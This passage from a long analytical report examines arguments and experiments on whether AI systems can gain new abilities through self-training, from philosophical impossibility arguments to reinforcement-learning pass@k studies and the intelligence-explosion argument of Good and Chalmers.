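Here $f_\theta$ is the function that the network computes with weights $\theta$, and $\ell$ measures its error on an example with input $x_i$ and correct output $y_i$. Training looks for the weights in $\Theta$ that minimize the average error over $n$ examples. Engineers choose the error measure, and they set $\Theta$ when they choose the network architecture. A model that trains on its own successful attempts changes the examples but not $\Theta$, so premise 2 is true for this kind of self-improvement.

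Landgrebe and Smith (2021) argue in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* that an AI cannot evolve cognitively by improving itself. They divide systems into two classes. A "logic system", such as a steam engine doing its normal work, has a fixed phase space, meaning that the same variables always suffice to describe it. A complex system, such as an organism, a language or the weather, gains and loses variables. For example, when a child learns to walk or to play tag, the child's behaviour can vary along a new dimension. They count every neural network as a logic system because it is an algorithm. They also deny that engineers could prepare an environment in which an AI would evolve by itself.

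Complex systems are also "non-ergodic", meaning that one history of the system can differ systematically from the average over all its possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble devised by the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the mean wealth of a very large group grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins as often as they lose has a growth factor of $\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.949$ per round, a loss of about 5%. If everyone starts with £1, the expected wealth after 100 rounds is about £131, but the typical player has about half a penny.

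The gamble is a simple case with known rules. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are far more severely non-ergodic, because new kinds of event keep appearing and no sample of the past represents the future. A model can therefore have a very low error on its training examples without any guarantee about what it will do next.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that there is no guarantee, but a system may work without one, and a brain also has only its past to learn from. They answer that brains can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, that this is what intelligence is, and that mathematics can't capture it. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they have shown at most a practical impossibility with the mathematics now in use. They would have to prove that no other kind of model could ever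 work, and they don't. He also asks why an AI system would need exact predictions when people, including drivers, get by with inexact ones. He adds that Thurner and colleagues, the specialists whom Landgrebe and Smith cite on complex systems, describe such systems as algorithmic. In *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do* (2024), a reply to a collection of papers about their book, Landgrebe and Smith still held that no machine would ever have general intelligence.

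In their latest essay, Landgrebe and Smith nevertheless make a concession that weakens the four-step argument. Defenders of neural networks often appeal to the universal approximation theorem. Under this theorem, a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes, provided the layer is large enough and uses a suitable non-linear operation. Landgrebe and Smith accept that this shows "representational capacity is not the bottleneck". They object instead that training may never find the right weights, and that for a complex system there may be no stable function to find.

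Premise 2 is also much less restrictive when an agent edits its own program. The candidates are then all the programs that can be written in its programming language, including ones that build and train networks with a different design. This set is still "given", but only in the sense that the set of all English sentences is given to a novelist. The objective is usually a tighter constraint, because people choose the tests that determine which edits are kept.

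An outermost program always controls the system, even when the system rewrites its tests, and a critic may add this to the argument. But the laws of physics also govern a brain throughout the time it learns to read. The critic would have to show that the fixed program prevents the relevant changes, not just that it is fixed.

### Engine blocks and coconuts

Without the third premise, the other two do not lead to the conclusion. Roli and colleagues base their case for it on affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an environment presents to an agent with goals. An engine block is meant to drive a car, but it could also be the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a holder for wine bottles or, because it has sharp corners, a tool for cracking coconuts. They argue that nobody could list all its uses in advance or deduce one use from another, so knowing everything about engine blocks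 as paperweights would not reveal that they can crack coconuts.

Organisms find such uses all the time when they improvise. Roli and colleagues say that an algorithm cannot, because it works from a predefined ontology, a set of object types, properties and relations, and anything new it produces is a combination of these. They compare this ontology to LEGO bricks, which can make an enormous number of models. If someone adds sticky tape and a cutter, the pieces can take any shape, and nobody can list all the possibilities.

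They argue that ordinary forms of reasoning can't supply the missing categories. Induction can take a learner from many black ravens to "all ravens are black" only if the learner already has the categories *raven* and *black*. Deduction draws out what the premises contain. Abduction, or reasoning back to a likely explanation, picks from causes the reasoner already knows, as when a driver whose car won't start suspects the battery. Updating probabilities doesn't help either, since a program that keeps refining the use of engine blocks as paperweights will never discover that they can crack coconuts. The paper holds that robots have the same limitation, and attributes it to an algorithm having no needs, so nothing matters to it.

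The argument works well against the program they describe in most detail, an automated planner that searches for a sequence of actions using a hand-written list of objects and effects. Yet they grant that even this planner could discover the coconut-cracker if it knew that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting a breakable thing against such a corner breaks it, and that coconuts are breakable. The important question is therefore whether a system could acquire those categories and facts for itself.

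A neural network doesn't start with such a list. It may receive only the brightness of pixels, and training produces intermediate features, such as edges and textures, that no programmer specified. Roli and colleagues could answer that these features were implicit in the pixels, since they limit their claim to properties that the original ontology did not "at least implicitly" include. But that qualification weakens their argument considerably, because every photograph anyone will ever take is implicit in a grid of pixels, and every program is implicit in a computer's instruction set. If implicit possibilities count as already present, "only selecting" one of them could still be a great discovery.

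Asking a current language model for other uses for an engine block would settle nothing, because the paper, including its coconut example, has been online since January 2022 and may be in the model's training data.

### Fodor's argument about concepts

Jerry Fodor had already made a similar but more rigorous argument about people in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and in a debate the same year about the work of the psychologist Jean Piaget.

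Suppose an experimenter sorts cards into two piles, and a volunteer has to work out the rule. The volunteer guesses that the cards on the left are the red ones, sees a red circle go to the right, and tries again with "red and square". This guess fits every later card, so the volunteer has learned the rule. Fodor thought that all concept learning works like this: the learner forms a hypothesis and checks it against experience. But nobody can form the hypothesis "red and square" without already being able to represent red, square and their combination. Testing can therefore show a learner which of its concepts fits, but can't give it a concept it couldn't already express.

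Piaget believed that children pass through stages, each with a more powerful logic than the one before. Fodor replied that children could not get from one stage to the next by learning, because a child whose thought has no equivalent of "all" or "some" cannot consider the hypothesis that a word means "all". He concluded that every basic concept must be innate, and was notorious for including *carburettor* among them.

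If Fodor was right, an AI system that learns by testing hypotheses can never enrich its own system of concepts. However, he allowed that a mind might come to have a richer system through maturation, or even a blow to the head, and denied only that this would be learning. This exception matters more for machines than for children, because an agent that edits its own code can make a change without representing the result, find that its test scores have risen, and keep the change. Whether this counts as learning doesn't affect whether the system has acquired new representations.

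Susan Carey disputes the account of learning itself. She argues that children can learn a set of symbols as placeholders, which at first have little meaning beyond their relations to one another, and can later give them content by analogy with things they already understand. Her main example is the list of number words. Georges Rey and other critics respond that the crucial analogy depends on the thought "one more", which the child must already be able to think. They have a point, since Carey's learner starts with every component it needs. The dispute is largely about whether a learner that has all the components of a concept, and a way to combine them, already has the concept.

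Joshua Rule, Joshua Tenenbaum and Steven Piantadosi suggest a way around this dispute in *The Child as Hacker* (2020). They liken knowledge to computer code and learning to programming. All ordinary programming languages can express the same computations, so a programmer never extends what the language can express. Programmers still create functions, libraries and whole languages that change what they can write next, even though none of these would count as new by Fodor's standard. They also make code faster, more general, easier to reuse or simpler to understand, as well as more accurate. On this view, Fodor can be right about what a learner is able to express without explaining much about what it will actually come to think.

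### What a learner can express and what it can reach

To make the distinction exact, suppose a learner builds programs from 10 basic operations, and the solution to some problem is one particular sequence of 12 operations. There are $10^{12}$ sequences of that length. With a million attempts, the learner can try only one in a million of them, so it will almost certainly fail.

Now suppose that the learner has worked on easier problems and found two three-step routines that keep being useful. There are only 1,000 possible three-step sequences, so finding these was cheap. It saves each of them as a single new operation, which gives it 12 operations in all. If the solution to the hard problem consists of four uses of these routines, it is now a four-step program. There are

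$$12^4 = 20{,}736$$

sequences of four steps, and the learner can try them all with about a fiftieth of its budget. The solution was expressible from the beginning, but it has only now become reachable.

Saving routines also makes programs that don't use them harder to find by blind search. A 12-step program that uses neither routine was one of $10^{12}$ candidates and is now one of $12^{12}$, or nearly nine trillion. A million attempts used to be just enough to try every six-step sequence, but with 12 operations there are almost three million of those. The learner can still try every five-step sequence, and some of these unpack into 15 basic operations. It can therefore reach some longer programs but may miss some six-step ones it would have found before, which the test of range allows.

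Kevin Ellis and colleagues built a working system of this kind, DreamCoder, which they described in 2021. It repeats three phases. While "awake", it searches for short programs that solve a set of problems, guided by a neural network that estimates which operations are likely to help. In one "sleep" phase, it looks for pieces that its programs have in common and saves them to a library if doing so reduces the combined length of the programs and the library. In the other, it makes up problems by running random programs built from the library, and trains the network to recognise which operations solve them.

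DreamCoder builds its library in layers. Working on lists of numbers, it built a routine for filtering a list, used that to build one for finding the largest number, and used that to find the *n*th largest. It could then sort a list with a short program that finds the largest number, then the second largest, and so on. The same program takes 32 function calls when written in the original operations, and Ellis and colleagues estimated that a brute-force search would take more than $10^{72}$ years to find it. With the library, DreamCoder found it within minutes. In another test, they gave it a minimal set of operations from an early version of the language Lisp, and it rediscovered general tools that human programmers use, such as applying one function to every item in a list.

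DreamCoder is a clear counterexample to premise 3 as critics need it. It only selects from programs that its starting operations could already express, yet it gains units it lacked before and can learn things it previously had no practical chance of learning. But calling it a new kind of mind would overstate the result. The new problems it could solve belonged to the same areas as the ones it practised on, and its cycle of waking and sleeping never changed. People also chose the starting operations and supplied problems of graded difficulty, without which it would have had no easily found early routines to save.

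### Whether a system can learn from its own outputs

Another version of the argument comes from information theory. Let $W$ be the facts about the world, $D$ the data that people collected, $\theta$ the weights of a model trained on those data, and $\theta'$ its weights after further training on its own outputs. Each of these depends on the world only through the one before it:

$$W \rightarrow D \rightarrow \theta \rightarrow \theta'$$

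For any chain of this kind, a theorem called the data-processing inequality says that

$$I(W;\theta') \le I(W;\theta) \le I(W;D)$$

The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the average number of bits of information about $A$ that knowing $B$ provides. Processing $B$ can preserve or reduce this quantity but never raise it. A model that trains on its own writing therefore learns nothing new about the world. In a simple case, if an election took place after the model's data ended, no amount of further processing will make the model certain of the result.

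The theorem is sound, but mutual information doesn't measure the computation needed to use information. For example, the product of two 300-digit primes determines both primes, so by this measure anyone who has the product already has complete information about them. Nobody knows a practical way to find the primes from the product with an ordinary computer. If someone found them after a year of computing, the mutual information would be unchanged, but they could answer a question they couldn't answer before. Similarly, the rules of chess determine the best move in every position, and AlphaZero became a superhuman player from those rules and games against itself.

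*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Yilun Xu and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure that counts only the information that an observer with limited computing power can extract. By that measure, processing data can increase the information it provides. For example, the problems DreamCoder invents contain no new information about the world, but practising on them makes its later searches more efficient.

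The theorem also has little to do with cognitive evolution, which depends on how a system organises the information it already has. Karmiloff-Smith's French-speaking child reorganised a phrase she already used correctly. Nanda's network first memorised several thousand sums, then learned a method that made the memorised answers unnecessary. A system could even lose information about the world by forgetting details, yet become able to learn more because it kept a better rule.

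A further reply is that few self-improving systems are closed loops. If a system also receives feedback $F$ from outside, the chain no longer holds, and the chain rule for mutual information gives

$$I(W;\theta,F) = I(W;\theta) + I(W;F \mid \theta)$$

The last term is the information in the feedback that the model did not already contain, and it may be small. A pass-or-fail result supplies at most one bit, which it can reach only when the two outcomes are equally likely. If one attempt in a thousand passes, each result supplies at most 0.011 bits on average, so a thousand attempts supply at most about 11 bits.

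The source of the feedback also matters. A proof checker works out the consequences of fixed rules, so it gives a system that already has those rules help with computation but no new facts. A laboratory measurement or a customer's complaint adds new information, and tests that people write contain information about what they want. Fresh feedback also reduces Landgrebe and Smith's worry about fixed samples, though a system in a changing environment may always be somewhat out of date.

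### Which premises survive

Premise 1 is true if "pattern recognition" means learning from statistical regularities, but in that sense it gives no reason to think AI systems face a limit that human minds don't. Premise 2 holds for most current systems, because people set their objectives and further training doesn't change their network architecture. The fixed architecture matters because a given architecture rules out some functions. The premise is much weaker when applied to a system that can rewrite its own programs.

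Premise 3 is true of what a learner can express, but not of what it can learn with a realistic amount of time and data. The conclusion follows only if the premise is true of both, because a mind changes in kind when what it can realistically learn changes. So the argument does not prove that self-improvement can't lead to cognitive evolution. The information-theoretic version still supports the narrower claim that a sealed system cannot discover facts on which its data and rules have no bearing.

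Critics can still argue that today's systems only become more reliable at things they could already do. Some researchers interpret the results of reinforcement learning on language models this way. But this is a claim about particular systems and training methods, and experiments are needed to test it.

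## Does training on its own results give a model new abilities?

The most relevant experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers. Developers usually make reasoning models this way, and researchers disagree about how wide a range of things these models can learn later.

### The self-training loop

One round has four steps:

1. The model receives a problem and writes several separate attempts, often 8 or 16. It picks each word partly at random, so the attempts differ.
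2. A checker marks each attempt. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code against a set of tests.
3. The training procedure adjusts the weights so that the successful attempts become more likely and the failed ones less likely.
4. The adjusted model attempts the next batch of problems.

Chen and colleagues trace this loop back to STaR, a 2022 method that trained a model on the reasoning that led it to correct answers, then repeated the process. People still supply the problems, the answers and the training code, so the model is only partly improving itself.

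Most of the studies below use a version that scores each attempt against the others in its group. If $r_i$ is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, attempt $i$ receives the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. Suppose two attempts out of eight succeed. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. These scores determine how strongly, and in which direction, each attempt pushes the weights.

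If all eight attempts fail, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that this happens most often on problems just beyond what the model can do. A problem the model solves 2% of the time produces at least one success in about 15% of groups of eight, while a problem it solves once in ten thousand attempts does so in fewer than one group in a thousand. The loop therefore mostly strengthens solutions the model already sometimes finds, which is the main reason to suspect that it adds no new abilities.

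### Reliability and coverage

To test that suspicion, researchers need to know what a model can solve at all, not just what it usually solves. They use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For $N$ problems, where the model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each independent attempt, the average is

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

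Before training, a model might solve an algebra problem and a geometry problem 2% of the time each. After training, it might solve the algebra problem 90% of the time but never solve the geometry problem.

| | Algebra | Geometry | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99.4% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is more than twenty times better than the untrained version on first attempts, but the untrained version does better when each gets 35 or more attempts at every problem. Training has made the model more reliable, but it can now solve fewer problems. This report calls the share of problems a model solves within a large number of attempts its "coverage", because "range" already refers to what a system can learn next.

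Performance on the geometry problem can drop because the model uses the same weights for both problems and the procedure maximises the average reward. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) observed losses of this kind in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, where some skills got worse while the total score rose.

### The finding that coverage does not grow

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found much the same pattern in real models. They compared models before and after the loop. For mathematics, they started with base models that had learned from text: Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. For programming and questions about images, they started with models that had also learned to follow instructions. With only a few attempts per problem, the trained versions solved more problems.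 With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and usually overtook them.

The most informative figures come from a model with 7 billion weights, trained on 2,000 hard mathematics problems and tested on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

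Most of the gain in reliability came in the first 150 steps, when coverage had barely changed. The next 300 steps raised reliability by about three points but lowered coverage by more than four.

Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school competition, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model 19, all of which the base model also solved. On a group of about fifty programming problems, the trained model solved 20 and its starting model 23. Only one of the trained model's 20 was a problem the starting model had not solved.

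Lucky guesses could inflate coverage. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one sound solution to five of the six AIME problems they checked, and the trained model to four, excluding one unclear case. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass every test.

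The evidence that training failed to extend coverage is stronger than the evidence that training reduced coverage. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms on the same 821 problems, three scored between 69.2% and 69.7% on pass@256, slightly above the base model's 69.1%. The other three scored slightly below it. Any loss therefore depends on the algorithm and on how long training lasts, but none of the six produced a notable gain.

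Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, did raise coverage. A distilled model with 7 billion weights beat its base model at every number of attempts. The network could therefore express better solutions than training on its own results had led it to, but it had lacked a way to reach them.

### Tasks on which the base model fails

One of the first replies, ProRL ("prolonged reinforcement learning", 2025), claimed that longer and more carefully controlled training does extend what a model can solve. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), ProRL's evidence came from tasks on which the base model did poorly, specifically a set of two-dimensional letter puzzles. The paper adds that such evidence often comes from training on a large mixture of problems, which makes it hard to tell what the model learned from which problems.

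Sun and colleagues therefore built a cleaner test from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a text language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in its training data. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain sequence of colours. A model with 4 billion weights made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles and failed every time. Given those 12,800 failures, its average success rate was probably below one in 4,000.

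The ordinary loop made no progress on these puzzles, as the formula for the scores predicts. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a factory handled correctly. This also stalled after about 100 steps, but it had taught the model enough to produce complete solutions very rarely. They then switched back to all-or-nothing marking. For roughly 450 more steps the model fully solved fewer than 1% of its puzzles. Its success rate then rose abruptly, and it eventually solved essentially the whole test set.

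This is good evidence that the loop can extend coverage, and that the results of Yue and colleagues do not hold for all reinforcement learning. But the success depended on people who could supply a suitable hint. Partial credit gives the model more information than a pass or fail, but it was available only because each puzzle came with many test cases. In a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the model stayed at zero even with partial credit.

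Wang and colleagues suggest how greater reliability can turn into new coverage. As in the earlier ten-step example, the chances of getting independent steps right multiply. A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time solves the whole problem about 0.24% of the time ($0.3^5$). If training on single steps raises its success rate on each step to 70%, it solves the whole problem about 17% of the time ($0.7^5$). The researchers count solving the problem as a new capability because the base model would usually fail even with 128 attempts.

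A five-step problem doesn't show that training makes new solutions reachable, because the untrained model would have a 91% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts. The argument is much stronger with twenty steps, where the untrained model would succeed about once in 29 billion attempts and the trained one about once in 1,250. Nobody will make 29 billion attempts at a school mathematics problem, so training has made reachable a solution that the model could previously produce only in principle, even though it only made the model better at steps it already knew.

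Wang and colleagues trained models only on single operations in four made-up or unfamiliar algebraic systems, then gave them problems with two to five operations. The models' success rates on these longer problems correlated with the product of their success rates on the individual operations, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

### Combining skills and inventing strategies

Whether models can combine skills they learned separately seems to depend on the task. In *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematical tests, models often scored above 69% on the individual skills they had practised but almost always failed when a problem needed two of them together. Sun and colleagues had more success with programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on single complications, such as a moving box or gravity, their model solved 60 to 70% of problems that combined them, up from almost none. They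 suggest that programs are easier to combine because the model can join two pieces of code, whereas a mathematical problem may need a new idea to connect its parts.

Training on combined problems also helps. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training on problems made by joining two existing ones, so that the answer to one becomes part of the other. A model with 4 billion weights trained this way scored 69% on chains of three problems, which were longer than any it had trained on, while the same model trained on the original problems scored 40%. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the Countdown game, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations and found that trained models succeeded with more numbers than they had practised on, and with trees of unfamiliar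 shapes. Those results are hard to explain if the model just repeats solutions it has memorised.

Models do far worse when the skills they already have are not enough. In the *OMEGA* tests, scores stayed near zero in most settings that required a new kind of solution. Sun and colleagues found almost no success on bouncing-ball problems with qualitatively new behaviour, such as starting positions from which the ball repeats its path exactly.

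In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) looked for new strategies more directly because they controlled which strategies the model had seen. They gave a model with 1.5 billion weights arithmetic problems in a system of eleven numbers with scrambled names. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, which is easiest to find by working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backwards. One copy of the model learned from examples that only worked forwards, another from examples that only worked backwards, and a third from a mixture of both. All three copies then went through the self-training loop on longer problems.

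The forward-only copy levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only copy at about 50%. Neither discovered the other method. The copy that had seen both at first chose between them at random, but it soon learned which suited each problem and rose above 95%. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that the loop mainly selects and improves existing strategies. That is a fair reading of their experiment, but they trained one small model for at most 1,000 steps, so the result doesn't rule out larger models inventing new strategies.

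A stronger model can supply the missing strategy. Cai and colleagues looked for problems at the edge of what five models could solve, and in each of three rounds chose about twenty for a stronger model to solve with full working. The five models learned from these solutions before going through the usual loop. Their average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas the usual loop alone lowered it by half a point. This shows that a model may need only a little help, but the help came from outside, so the gain wasn't purely the models' own.

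### A few decisions

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) makes it harder to say whether training gives a model new abilities or makes its old ones reliable. Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion weights and tested it on 120 AIME problems. As in the earlier work, training roughly doubled the success rate on a single attempt (pass@1), from 10.3% to 19.8%, but the advantage had vanished by 256 attempts, when the base model had solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%.

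Zhang and colleagues then let the two models write solutions together. The base model wrote as usual except where the two models disagreed on the most likely next word (or part of a word). At those positions, about 4% of the total, the researchers used the trained model's choice. The combination recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1.

Some of that gain was superficial. The trained model always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same recovered 35% of the improvement. But imitating its other habits did not work. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before it checked a step, yet when Zhang and colleagues used a fixed rule to insert "Wait" into the base model's solutions, pass@1 fell to 4.5%. The trained model had apparently learned something about when a step was worth checking, which the fixed rule could not reproduce.

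Given 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, more than either model alone. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model narrowly is not. If the result holds up, a model's own pass@k can understate what training has taught it, because the trained model writes less varied solutions and wastes some of its extra attempts. Zhang and colleagues avoid claiming that the training created solutions the base model could never have produced, which no finite number of attempts could establish.

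These experiments used models that are small by current standards, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and most of the training runs were short. They are a poor guide to what the much larger runs inside AI companies can do. But they show that both outcomes are possible, and that a higher score on first attempts is weak evidence for either.

### When the model sets its own problems

In the loop described so far, people supply the problems, and progress stops when the remaining ones are all too easy or too hard. Self-play avoids this because the opponent improves along with the player. AlphaZero (2017) started with random weights and the rules of chess, shogi or Go, and trained its network to predict the moves its own searches ranked highest and the eventual winner of each game. Since it played against itself, its opponent was always about as strong as it was, and the games kept providing a useful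 training signal.

Yue and colleagues give two reasons why language models may not repeat AlphaZero's success. There are vastly more possible texts than moves in a board game, so a model that began at random would almost never write a correct solution. Language models therefore start from what they learned from human text, which steers their attempts towards familiar kinds of reasoning. An attempt that departs from these is much more likely to be nonsense than a discovery, and training then makes similar attempts less likely.

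Absolute Zero (2025) applies self-play to reasoning by having one language model both set and solve problems about short computer programs. For example, it writes a program and an input, then predicts the output. Running the program gives the correct answer, so nobody has to write one. The model gets a higher reward for setting problems it solves only occasionally, and no reward for problems it always or never solves. This addresses the problem of groups in which every attempt scores zero.

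Chen and colleagues describe two similar systems. R-Zero trains a challenger to set problems at the edge of a solver's ability, and Agent0 extends the approach to tasks that require tools. Both start with no human-written problems, but their underlying models have already learned from human writing, so "zero" is an exaggeration. Chen and colleagues also report that the challenger tends to settle on a narrow range of problems that earn a reward, so it can stop producing novel ones. Without strict control over the training data and the reward, such systems usually collapse.

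AlphaZero needed no human examples, but it did have a perfect way to determine who won. A language model that writes its own programming puzzles has an equally strict test for its solutions, but not for most of the work people would like it to learn from those puzzles.

### Results that are new to mathematics

Open mathematical problems have an advantage over benchmarks as tests, because the model can't have copied an answer that nobody knew. An early example is FunSearch, a 2023 DeepMind system that Chen and colleagues credit with improved bounds for the cap set problem. The problem is to find the most points one can choose from a certain kind of grid without any three lying on a line. A language model wrote programs to construct these sets, an automatic checker scored them, and the best programs went back into the model's context as examples to improve on. In eight dimensions, the system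 found a set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496. A computer can verify this result by checking the points, without relying on the model.

But the language model's weights never changed, so the discovery added new knowledge without giving the model a new ability. FunSearch drew on the order of a million programs from the model and kept the few that were useful. This fits fairly well with Yue and colleagues' view that a model can have valuable solutions within its coverage that it would hardly ever produce on a first attempt, and that a good checker can find them.

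The same caution applies when a model proves an open conjecture after self-training. A proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, can confirm that the conclusion follows. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem and that the result is not already in the literature. Even then, a correct and original proof shows what the whole system can do with all its attempts and tools. To credit the training with a new ability, researchers would have to show that the earlier version of the model fails with the same tools and number of attempts.

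### New representations and later learning

These results all concern the problems a model can solve, whereas cognitive evolution requires a change in units or flow that alters what the model can learn next. The evidence for a change in units is weak. Sun and colleagues call their model's sudden rise in scores "grokking", the term used for the change in Nanda's clock-arithmetic network. But Nanda's team found the circles inside the network, while Sun and colleagues base their claim on scores, which can jump for other reasons. The best evidence for a change in flow comes from Krishnamurthy and colleagues, whose model learned to choose how to reason based on the type of problem. This was a real but small change in organisation, connecting two methods the model already had.

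Sun and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to the test of range, though they designed it for another purpose. They first trained a model on basic Manufactoria puzzles instead of giving partial credit. They then trained one copy on puzzles about repeating colour patterns, and another on puzzles of similar difficulty that required reading the colours as binary digits and comparing numbers. Finally, they trained both copies on the family of puzzles that the original model could not solve. The copy trained on patterns learned to solve nearly all of these puzzles, while the other made little progress.

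So two versions of one model, after lessons of similar difficulty, differed greatly in what they could learn next. That is a change in range by the definition used here, but a very narrow one, because patterns and sequences of coloured tape have a lot in common, and the researchers chose the lessons. A convincing case would need a model that chose its own practice and then learned faster in a subject unlike anything it had practised.

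The loop can also reduce what a model can learn. In the worked example, the untrained model solved the geometry problem 2% of the time, so about one in seven groups of eight attempts would have contained a success to learn from. After training, no group contains a success, so the same loop can no longer teach the model geometry.

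## Can an AI improve the process that improves it?

In most of these experiments, people wrote the training loop, and it worked much the same way in the last round as in the first. If a system could improve the loop too, each round might produce a better loop as well as a better model, and later rounds could achieve more than earlier ones. According to the best-known argument about such machines, they would soon far surpass human intelligence.

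### The argument for an intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) pairs this argument with a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, who suspected that machines could build others more complex than themselves above a critical size, below which the process would degenerate.

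Good's argument has a gap. The machine he defines can design better machines than people can, but it doesn't follow that it can design one better than itself. It could presumably repeat what its makers did, but that would only produce another machine like it.

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill the gap in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He uses "AI" for a machine of at least human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises, each of which assumes that nothing such as a war or a deliberate halt gets in the way:

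1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.

The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it so that it yields more intelligent systems. He argues that an extendible method will produce AI, that people will soon be able to extend the method, and that the extended method will yield AI+. Ordinary reproduction reliably produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible because parents can't easily improve the process to have more intelligent children. Copying a human brain in software might not be extendible either, since people could make a perfect copy without learning how to make a better brain. He thinks programming and machine learning are much more likely to be extendible.

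The training of language models has been extendible so far, because more data, more computing power and better procedures have repeatedly produced more capable models, but it may not remain so. If a model gets most of its ability from human writing, training might be more like reproduction than Chalmers expected, good at passing on what people already know but poor at going beyond it. The experiments on self-training don't rule this out.

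Chalmers argues for the third premise by induction. If every system can design a slightly more intelligent successor, a long enough series of successors reaches AI++. This relies on his proportionality thesis, which Yampolskiy summarises as the claim that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation. If each generation were 10% more intelligent than the last, the twenty-fifth would be more than ten times as intelligent as the original, assuming intelligence can be meaningfully measured on such a scale.

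At every step, the induction needs both the proportionality thesis, which concerns the designer's skill, and extendibility, which concerns the designer's method. If the method has reached its limit, even a designer far more brilliant than the one before it will produce nothing better.

### Whether the gains grow or shrink

Suppose that the first round of self-improvement raises a system's score by $g$ points, and that each later gain is $r$ times the one before. After $n$ rounds the total gain is

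$$g + rg + r^2g + \dots + r^{n-1}g = g\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r} \qquad (r \neq 1)$$

If $r$ is below 1, the total approaches $g/(1-r)$ and never passes it. If $r$ is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. The table gives the totals for a first gain of 10 points.

| $r$ | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.4 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 41.0 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 100 |
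| 1.0 | 50 | 100 | 200 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 61.1 | 159.4 | 572.7 | No limit |

After three rounds, the totals are 27.1 for $r = 0.9$ and 33.1 for $r = 1.1$. A short, noisy experiment could easily fail to distinguish a process that will level off from one that won't.

A process that improves itself can also level off quickly. In an example from Yampolskiy, an optimising compiler applied to its own code might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, then stop getting faster after a few more rounds.

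In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad thinks the evidence favours shrinking gains, partly because good ideas become harder to find. He cites research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who calculated that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also notes that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in computer chess.

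Chalmers responded to the general worry about diminishing returns by arguing that small differences in design ability can have large effects. His example was that an average person in Turing's position would not have designed a computer. This is a weak reply, because one historical case can't show that the pattern would continue, and Turing had colleagues working on similar ideas.

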